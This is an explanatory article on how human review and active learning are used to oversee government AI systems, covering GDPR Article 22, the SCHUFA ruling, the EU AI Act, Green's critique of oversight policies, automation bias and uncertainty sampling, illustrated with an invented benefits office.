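# Human review and active learning as ways of holding government AI accountable

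## What human review, active learning and accountability mean

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose tax returns for audit, flag benefit claims that may contain mistakes, and sort responses to public consultations on policy. These systems make errors, and governments often respond to concerns about them by promising that an official will check the output. This arrangement is commonly called a "human in the loop". Officials can also contribute earlier by labelling the examples from which a system learns. In active learning, the system selects which examples people label next, usually those for which its predictions are least certain. Supporters of both designs expect them to make government AI more transparent and more accountable to the people it affects.

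This section defines its terms using an invented benefits office that pays housing support. A model gives every claim a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the claim contains an error. Claims that score above 0.8 go to a caseworker. One claimant works irregular hours in a restaurant, so the income she declares rarely matches her employer's monthly report. Her claim scores 0.9, although it is correct.

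### Two places where people enter

Human judgement affects this woman's claim at two points, though she will probably notice only the first. A caseworker reads the flagged claim and decides what to pay. Months earlier, other staff marked thousands of old claims "error" or "no error", and the developers trained the model on those labels. A label doesn't change anyone's payment when someone enters it, but it later affects everyone whose claim looks similar. If the labellers habitually marked irregular income as an error, the model will give high scores to waiters and taxi drivers in general.

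Computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both human review and active learning. Baum and Laux (2026) object in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the phrase covers both an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries about uncertain examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation, even though the two affect any given decision quite differently. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase now merges three traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's actions can serve as training material.

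Human review and active learning can overlap in practice. If the benefits office uses its caseworkers' verdicts to retrain its model, a hurried verdict on the restaurant worker's claim settles her payment and also becomes a training example for the next version.

### In, on and out of the loop

The terms have a narrower use for decisions about people. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. In a human-out-of-the-loop design, nobody can override the system. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from the PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, makes similar distinctions. Its examples, in the same order, are a doctor who consults an AI but makes the final diagnosis, a driver who alters a satellite navigation route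 on the way, and a shop's automatic product recommendations. It advises organisations to choose a design based on the probability and severity of harm from a wrong decision.

The first two designs differ in whether a decision takes effect if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux call the human in the loop a "gate", without whom the process cannot finish, and the human on the loop a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Suppose the benefits office sends a caseworker a daily list of proposed cuts. She is a gate if each cut needs her approval, and a switch if the cuts take effect after 48 hours unless she objects. The list might look the same to her either way, but if she is off sick for a week, no payments are cut under the first design, while under the second each proposed cut takes effect once its 48 hours have passed.

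Whether a human is in the loop also depends on the decision. Suppose the office suspends payment automatically as soon as a score passes 0.8, but a caseworker must approve a final refusal. A human is then in the loop for the refusal but not for the suspension. A claimant who waits six weeks for her review goes without rent support for that time, even though the office can truthfully say its system has a human in the loop.

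The timing of review also matters. A supervisor who watches a live dashboard can stop a cut before it takes effect. One who reads the logs every Friday can adjust the threshold or order retraining, which protects later claimants but doesn't change last week's decisions. Baum and Laux count both as on the loop, and they add a form in which people set limits in advance, as the office might by barring automatic cuts for households with children. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for a more distant role in which a human sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This arrangement copes with large volumes but detects harm to individuals late. The PDPC, by contrast, treats "over" and "on" as the same. The European Commission's ethics guidelines, as the law firm Kramer Levin summarises them in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines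 for Trustworthy AI*, define being in the loop as being able to intervene in every decision cycle, which is weaker than a duty to approve each decision. A claimant therefore learns little from being told that an agency has a human in the loop unless she knows which definition the agency is using.

Some researchers would go further and drop the loop metaphor from most discussion of deployed systems. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that indiscriminate talk of loops hides what the human does and what results from it, and lets writers present a system as favorably as possible, much as "greenwashing" does for polluters. The objection has force even against the strict definition, because a gate only guarantees that someone acted. If five caseworkers share 400 flagged claims over an eight-hour day, they have six minutes for each claim. A caseworker who clicks "approve"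 on every claim without opening the file is still in the loop by the causal test.

### What makes oversight effective

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Organisations often divide this work among several roles. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

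By this standard, counting approvals cannot show that the benefits office's oversight works. The office would need to know how many wrong cuts its caseworkers prevented and how many correct outputs they changed for the worse, since reviewers make errors too. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the next, they spot and override bad outputs. At the highest, people and the system together do better than either would alone. All of this is harder because, as Baum and Laux point out, there is no agreed standard for what counts as "safe enough".

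The Dagstuhl framework also lists what overseers need. To monitor well, they must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the time they have. A caseworker who sees the score of 0.9 but not the mismatch between two income records behind it lacks the information. Another may understand the mismatch but lack the authority to clear a flag without a manager's signature, and have little time because the target is eighty claims a day. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask similar questions about reviewers' time, data and options, and also ask how much of the liability falls on the person who signed.

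No caseworker can do all of this alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, someone studies patterns over days or weeks and redesigns or retrains the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The caseworker can clear the restaurant worker's flag, but only someone who looks across many files will see that the model keeps flagging restaurant workers. Baum and Laux give another reason to separate these roles, which is that a person who must act for the process to run is part of that process and may lack the critical distance to judge it. They would place an independent overseer at a higher level. In its guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends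 regular audits of the human oversight itself.

Automation bias and anchoring make a reviewer's job harder. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, as when the caseworker has payslips that explain the mismatch but confirms the error anyway. Anchoring is the tendency to keep one's own answer close to one already seen. A reviewer who might have put the overpayment at £20 on her own settles on £200 after seeing the model's figure of £300. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, so expertise does not remove the problem. An independent check is most useful when the reviewer could have reached her judgement without the system, and a score at the top of the file makes that harder.

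### Precision, recall and F1

An agency needs to count errors to judge a tool or the people who correct it, and three measures recur in the evidence. For example, a tool might sort responses to a public consultation by theme. One response raises cost, safety and noise. The tool finds cost and safety, misses noise, and adds no false themes.

Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are correct. Both of its findings are right, so precision is 2/2, or 1. Recall is the share of what was there to find that the tool found: two themes out of three, or 2/3. The F1 score combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean:

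F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a tool cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other. But F1 does not show which kind of mistake the tool makes. If the response had raised only cost and safety, and the tool had found both but wrongly added noise, precision would be 2/3, recall 1, and F1 again 0.8. The ministry would then attribute to the respondent a complaint she did not make, whereas in the first case it never learns that she complained about noise.

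In the benefits office, precision is the share of flagged claims that really contain an error, and recall is the share of all erroneous claims that the model flags. Low precision burdens people like the restaurant worker, while low recall lets wrong payments through, including underpayments that claimants may never notice. The office can estimate precision from the claims its caseworkers review anyway. Estimating recall also requires checking some claims that the model passed, so an office that reviews only flagged claims cannot do it. Both measures require someone to have established the right answer. If those people had already seen the tool's output, anchoring may have raised the score.

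### Accountability as a relation

An F1 score, however high, does not measure what happens to a claimant harmed by an error. That is a question of accountability, a word officials often use for almost any virtue of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly enough to check against the facts, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

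So one has to ask who answers to whom, about what, and with what possible consequences. The benefits office might answer to a court about whether a cut was lawful, to an audit body about whether the model was worth its price, or to a minister, who answers in turn to parliament. Each forum applies its own standards, and an audit body may find the system efficient without considering the restaurant worker's rent. For Bovens, the consequences go beyond fines to include bad publicity, a forced resignation and a forum's power to block or amend a decision. An ombudsman who can't punish anyone may still secure redress. Being held to account differs from merely supplying information because consequences are possible, even if none follow in a particular case.

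It is hard to decide who should answer for a decision because of what political scientists call the "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who did what. In the benefits office, a vendor built the model, analysts prepared the data, a manager set the threshold at 0.8 and a caseworker clicked "approve". Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, report that scholars disagree over whether the official, the agency or the vendor should be held accountable. Bovens finds that courts and administrative bodies commonly avoid the problem by holding the organisation as a whole to account, without working out each person's share. Gaube and colleagues warn that human review, by contrast, sometimes shifts responsibility from designers and organisations onto individual overseers,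 who become scapegoats for harm they had little power to prevent.

Disclosure does not create this relation. Suppose the office publishes the model's code, its precision and recall, and a plain description of how it works. Journalists, courts and claimants' lawyers would gain new material, and Bovens regards such openness as a very important prerequisite of accountability. But nobody has to read the page, and the office need not answer anyone who does. Bovens also separates consultation from accountability, because people who comment on a scheme before its launch contribute to the policy but cannot, by doing so, judge how the office later carries it out. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish transparency, which opens the logic of decisions to public scrutiny, from explainability, which gives the affected person reasons she can use to contest a decision. They distinguish both from accountability,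 which requires a responsible actor who can be held answerable. The restaurant worker might find the model described on a website and receive a letter citing a mismatch in her income, and still have no one with the power to restore her payment.

Much of the accountability that human review adds is inside the agency. The caseworker's approval leaves a record. Her team leader can ask why she overrode a score, or why she never overrides any, and can retrain or discipline her. This is an accountability relation, with an actor, a forum and consequences, but the claimant cannot see the record or question the caseworker. Bovens describes the official arrangement in most public organisations as hierarchical, with junior staff answering to their superiors and only the top of the organisation answering to the outside world.

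Accountability to the affected person also requires that she learn that a model flagged her claim and on what grounds, and that a tribunal, an ombudsman or a separate unit of the office must hear her objection and can get the decision changed. If the restaurant worker appeals and wins, the tribunal can restore her rent support, but the model will keep giving high scores to claims like hers until someone in the office corrects the labels and retrains it. Even accountability within the office may be weak for the staff who labelled the old claims, since no single payment can be traced to a single label.

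## Why laws require human review, and the case against relying on it

Governments want officials to treat like cases alike, but also to notice when a case is unusual. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes this as an old conflict in courts, schools, police forces and welfare offices, where officials apply general policy to particular people. An algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, including people whose circumstances its designers never considered. Requiring an official to review the output seems to give the agency both consistency and judgement, which is much of the appeal for legislators.

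### What supporters expect from a reviewer

People can catch mistakes that software misses and consider facts it never receives. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives an example of each. In the first, a misplaced comma turns an ordinary sum into a huge one, and an algorithm flags it as fraud, but a person would recognise the typing error. In the second, an applicant leaves the address field empty because her address is protected, and an algorithm draws the wrong conclusion. In the invented benefits office, a caseworker could ring the restaurant and learn why the claimant's income never matches her employer's report.

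Other arguments for review don't depend on accuracy. Green cites philosophical work on individual justice, which holds that decisions involving ethics or context require human judgement. Green also cites studies in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. A claimant may want someone to consider her explanation even if it doesn't change her payment.

Human review also makes a named official answerable for the outcome. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) treats correctly attributed responsibility as fundamental to a bureaucracy's legitimacy. A tribunal can ask a caseworker for her reasons and her superiors can discipline her, but neither is possible with a model. Agencies use a similar argument to defend contested tools. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, consult a model that predicts whether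 the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. According to Green, the county stresses that supervisors keep full discretion over which cases to investigate.

### When a decision is "solely automated"

The best-known legal rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such decisions if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention.

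Human review therefore affects the claimant differently depending on when it happens. If a caseworker meaningfully reviews a cut before it takes effect, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does, the office must qualify for one of the article's exceptions and give the claimant safeguards. An office can avoid providing those safeguards by adding a weak review and persuading a court that it counts, although the claimant keeps any right of appeal under administrative law.

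Regulators anticipated this. European data protection authorities state in joint guidelines that oversight must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture", and that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's Information Commissioner also holds that a decision stays within Article 22 if a human has only "rubber-stamped" it.

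The EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied a negative score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant would lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would owe her nothing under the article.

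Many public bodies also separate scoring from deciding. If caseworkers at the benefits office confirm nearly every flag above 0.8, then under the Court's reasoning the score may already be the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter. But the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, and the Court did not specify how closely someone must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

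The Dutch government has had to apply the threshold to software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for inspection. It asked the regulator for advice and in October 2024 received Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The government told parliament that, according to this advice, automated risk selection needs no specific legislation as long as any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) listed that intervention among the conditions for risk selection, together with checks for discrimination. In its response, the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, recorded the regulator's finding that meaningful intervention did not always follow selection, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to demonstrate it. The government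 had therefore decided that it needed no new law by relying on a safeguard that its own tax authority could not show was always in place.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft of the member states' first compromise text had dropped the change. Member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't begin until its members agree their own position, so the existing article still applies.

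### Rules about the quality of review

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whether or not the decisions they inform are solely automated. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers, usually the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers must catch.

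No agency has to meet these duties yet. The Act originally applied them to benefits systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

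The Dutch regulator describes what good review involves in more detail than either law does. It published its final guidance in July 2025. The accompanying notice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), divides the subject into people, technology and design, process, and governance. The March draft shows what these headings cover.

Under "people", the draft covers whether reviewers can use information that the algorithm lacks. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers should also understand in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results. Under "technology and design", the draft warns that a red risk score can suggest guilt, and that a label such as "potential fraudster" at the top of a file may bias how the reviewer reads the rest. It suggests adding randomly chosen people to the list of flagged cases, so that reviewers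 cannot assume every case is suspicious.

Process covers time, targets and authority. In one of the draft's examples, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but he cannot use his formal authority because nobody has told him how to change anything in the system. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists documented policies, training and continuing checks, including checks of override rates, as governance measures.

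The regulator presents the guidance as help for organisations and warned in the draft that it is not a checklist. The guidance does not settle when an output counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone "significantly", although an agency must know both to tell whether Article 22 applies. The regulator also cautioned in the draft that focusing on the quality of review can hide a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical however carefully someone reviews it.

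In the United States, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules cover systems whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. This test is closer to the SCHUFA ruling than to a literal reading of "solely". Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing.

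The 2021 wording of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Green quotes, requires specific points for human intervention in federal decisions with a high or very high impact, and says "the final decision must be made by a human". A system may make lower-impact decisions alone. Even for the higher-impact decisions, an official who approved every recommendation without reading it would still meet the requirement that a human make the final decision.

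### Green's argument against human oversight policies

Green thinks rules like these can leave people worse protected. He defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction. His criticism therefore applies to the caseworker's approval of a flag, and he supports other forms of public control over AI.

He first surveys 41 policy documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk assessment tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. He found them by searching legislation, academic work, news and vendors' documentation, so they are not a random sample of the world's rules. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require that human input be "meaningful". He then asks whether people can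 do what each approach requires of them.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions rarely affect the systems that cause most public anger, because a human already makes the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare. Where the restrictions apply, an agency can escape them by adding a nominal reviewer. Twelve of the policies also let people request human intervention after an automated decision, but people must know about this right and can use it only after the harm has begun.

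Discretion gives reviewers power, and Green argues that they use it badly. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from the advice of risk assessment tools, typically by detaining defendants when the advice was to release them. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Green reports one contrary result, an evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of their tool's errors, but concludes that the great majority of the research, much of it controlled experiments, suggests the opposite.

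Policies that call for "meaningful" input are meant to ensure that reviewers can override the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Judges already have the power to override. Policymakers propose explanations to help reviewers understand the algorithm, but in some studies explanations have increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Weighing all the information independently is also hard, because automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

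A related problem affects any agency that judges review by its override rate. Some of the guidance Green surveyed treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that a decision is really automated. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, raises a similar concern in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) about a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

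The override rate alone cannot show whether the review was good. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no recommendations and is right in 95 cases out of 100. A perfect reviewer would follow it 95 times and override its five errors. A reviewer who overrode five cases at random would have the same override rate, but on average she would reverse nineteen correct recommendations for every error she fixed. Green argues that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

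### How review can protect a bad system

Green's other main claim is that requiring human review makes faulty systems look acceptable. His chief example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green finds this reasoning circular because a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so judges have no reason to consult one that may not change any. The court was worried about errors and due process, and he thinks it should have examined the tool instead of relying on the judge.

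Human review also lets agencies and vendors take credit for an algorithm's successes while blaming staff for its failures. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy the technology.

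Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest to a failed automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened. She developed the idea by studying accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot. The EDPS quotes her observation that people cope badly with such last-minute handovers.

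Elish's point complicates the supporters' argument that review leaves someone answerable. A caseworker's signature makes it easier to assign responsibility, but she deserves it only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Fear of blame can also weaken the review. The Dutch draft notes that a reviewer who expects punishment for a wrong decision may be reluctant to challenge the algorithm.

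The first of Green's two main claims depends on evidence about human performance. He accepts that better design may improve that performance, and mentions promising results from having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The second claim would hold even if reviewers became excellent, because accurate review cannot remedy a system that violates rights when it works as intended. Good review might even make such a system harder to oppose. An agency that proves its reviewers catch errors has therefore answered only part of his objection.

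### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm and win public approval for it before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. He does not want agencies to simply remove the human reviewer and let algorithms run alone.

The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate at all. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs, and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. Green combines the two questions as follows.

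| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People mostly or wholly decide; an algorithm has a role only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or wholly decides | People mostly or wholly decide; an algorithm has a role only where research shows a benefit |

In the benefits office, checking that two copies of a rent figure match takes little discretion. Deciding whether hardship should excuse a claimant from repaying money takes a lot, so even an accurate model would have at most a supporting role in that decision.

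If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency should adopt the tool only if decisions improve and the reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. It should then keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

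The agency then publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Green suggests that state and federal agencies could adapt their existing procedure for publishing draft regulations and responding to public comments.

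This would move responsibility from caseworkers to the leaders who choose the system, but it has limits. A council can approve a bad tool, and officials tested in a laboratory do not face eighty claims a day. Public comments before a launch are only consultation in Bovens's terms. A council that can refuse approval has more power than commenters do, but it would still need to review the system again once it was in use. If an approved system wrongly flags the restaurant worker, she still needs someone to correct her claim.

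### Conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS agrees with much of Green's criticism. It lists common assumptions about oversight that it considers unsafe, including that reviewers know what to do, that they have real authority, and that explanations help them notice unusual failures. But it draws a different practical conclusion, and sets out what organisations should do to make review work.

The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues (2024). Three resemble needs in the Dagstuhl framework: a way to intervene, the relevant information and the authority to override an output. The fourth is "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer actively tries to prevent harm to the people affected. The EDPS makes organisations mainly responsible for meeting these conditions, and says they should provide time, training, decent working conditions and protection for staff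 who disagree with the system. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it were autonomous when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

Intentions may be the hardest of these to secure. The EDPS cites an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Public officials may behave differently from bank staff, but they also have targets and budgets that could compete with fairness.

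Some of the proposed remedies would produce the kind of evidence that Green demands. At airport security, software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners immediately whether they missed one. The benefits office could likewise add old claims with known errors to the caseworkers' queue to learn what share of those errors they catch. It could also have two caseworkers assess a difficult claim separately. The EDPS distinguishes this from checking a colleague's finished decision, because caseworkers who assess a claim separately can't influence each other's judgement. Both methods take staff time, which agencies often hoped to save by buying the system.

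Johann Laux's 2023 defence of oversight under the AI Act assumes that reviewers will sometimes fail, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". As the EDPS summarises it, organisations should justify their use of a system in writing, rotate people through oversight roles, involve several people in decisions, and give each oversight body a narrow mandate. They should publish the results of tests on whether oversight works, and affected people should be able to challenge them in court. Green's proposal also requires a written justification and empirical tests. It adds a public vote that can stop a system before it harms someone, while Laux adds the courts, which can act afterwards.

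Much of this concerns the people around the reviewer. Advisers in Polish job centres were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Training the advisers or redesigning their screens would not have solved this. The Dutch draft warns of the same problem in strongly hierarchical organisations, and suggests a "team in the loop" when no single person understands both the claims and the algorithm.

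Schmitz and colleagues found similar problems between departments when they interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. Interviewees often described an adversarial relationship between project teams and the data protection or security units, which can veto projects. Some reduced a project's scope before those units saw it. Officials who had worked in teams that included both groups reported more successful projects and smoother oversight. The interviewees were recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, and there were too few of them to establish how common these experiences are. Nobody measured the success they reported. Still, their accounts suggest that two agencies with the same software and rules could have very different oversight.

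### Oversight of AI agents

Every rule discussed so far assumes that an official can identify an output to review. This is harder with AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal. Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring model with an agent that requests payroll records, matches them to claims, calculates overpayments and drafts letters, in about thirty steps per claim. If a caseworker with eighty claims a day had to approve every step, she would have 2,400 to approve, or one every twelve seconds over eight hours. If she approved only the final letter, she would see a sum that depended on earlier choices, such as which of two employers' records the agent had used.

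It is also unclear which of those steps would legally count as the decision. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that a court might choose an early one if the later steps draw strongly on it. In that case, a careful review of the letter could come too late to take the process outside Article 22.

Another reason existing public-sector oversight fits agents poorly is that it relies on approvals at particular moments. The officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed described approvals when, for example, a project begins, uses a new kind of data or moves from a proof of concept to an internal prototype. They generally do not treat oversight as a continuing task once a project is approved. But an agent generates events constantly, and the researchers argue that operating departments could not refer each one to a separate compliance unit.

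They recommend moving day-to-day supervision into the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination. The agency would test the whole system on its actual tasks before deployment, monitor the agent's actions as they happen, assign responsibility across departments, protect against security threats and arrange independent audits. In the benefits office, caseworkers might approve only the steps that change a payment or send a letter, while other staff review logs of the rest. But Schmitz and colleagues noted in 2025 that no formal framework for auditing agents was well established yet.

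Their interviews also raise doubts about who would do this work. Interviewees said that staff outside the digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw supervising imperfect tools as an extra burden. The researchers therefore want agencies to design the controls with these staff and in the staff's own working language, partly so that the agency can attribute an agent's actions to a person. But if that person cannot follow the agent's steps or lacks the time to stop them, she will be in the position Elish describes.

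## How active learning chooses the cases that people check

Public bodies don't have enough staff to check every case, so they need a rule for choosing which ones people see. In the invented benefits office, caseworkers see the claims that score above a threshold of 0.8. Active learning instead picks the cases where a person's answer should improve the model most.

### The labelling cycle

Most published applications use what Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, calls pool-based sampling, in which the software chooses from a large collection of unlabelled cases. Suppose the benefits office has 10,000 old claims that nobody has labelled. The cycle would run like this:

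1. Staff label a small starting set of perhaps 50 claims as "error" or "no error".
2. The developers train a model on those labels.
3. The model scores every claim that is still unlabelled.
4. A selection rule picks the next batch, say 20 claims.
5. Staff label the batch.
6. The developers retrain the model on all the labels collected so far.
7. The office repeats steps 3 to 6 until it decides to stop.

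The starting set is necessary because the selection rule relies on a model, which can't be trained without labels. Schröder, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Small-Text*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. In their experiment, they began with 25 labelled texts and added 25 more in each of 20 rounds, for a total of 525. The choice of starting set can matter a good deal. If the benefits office's first 50 claims include nobody with irregular hours, the early models will score the restaurant worker by her resemblance to people with quite different jobs.

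Settles uses an artificial example of 400 points in two overlapping groups to show why selection can help. A model trained on 30 randomly chosen points classified 70% of the rest correctly. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases the model is least sure about, raised this to 90% with the same number of points. Most of the random points lay far from the boundary between the groups, so they did little to help the model place it. The gain was smaller when Settles compared the two methods on real newsgroup posts.

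When claims are chosen in batches, the 20 most uncertain may be nearly identical, perhaps because they all come from staff at one restaurant. Labelling all 20 then adds little to labelling one. Settles describes methods that require variety within each batch as well as uncertainty.

### Measuring uncertainty

Three measures of uncertainty are common. In the notation used here, P(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for case x, and y₁ and y₂ are the most probable and second most probable labels.

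Least confidence = 1 − P(y₁|x)

Margin = P(y₁|x) − P(y₂|x)

Entropy = −Σ P(y|x) log₂ P(y|x), summed over all the possible labels

The software selects the cases with the highest least-confidence value, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. Least confidence uses only the probability of the top label, margin is the difference between the top two probabilities, and entropy uses the probabilities of all the labels.

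When there are only two labels, all three measures put the cases in the same order. Let p be the larger of the two probabilities and 1 − p the other. Least confidence is 1 − p, margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 1, least confidence falls from 0.5 to 0, margin rises from 0 to 1, and entropy falls from 1 to 0. Each measure depends only on p and moves in one direction as p rises, so each ranks the cases by how close p is to 0.5. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) plots the three curves and implements only least confidence because the measures give the same order.

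| Model's score for "error" | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 |

The last row is the restaurant worker's claim. Her score of 0.9 is high enough to send her file to a caseworker under the office's threshold, but uncertainty sampling would skip it because the model, though wrong about her, is confident. The method selects claims that score near 0.5, where the model is least certain. Settles notes that least confidence amounts to the model's own estimate of the chance that it will mislabel a case, and that estimate can also be wrong.

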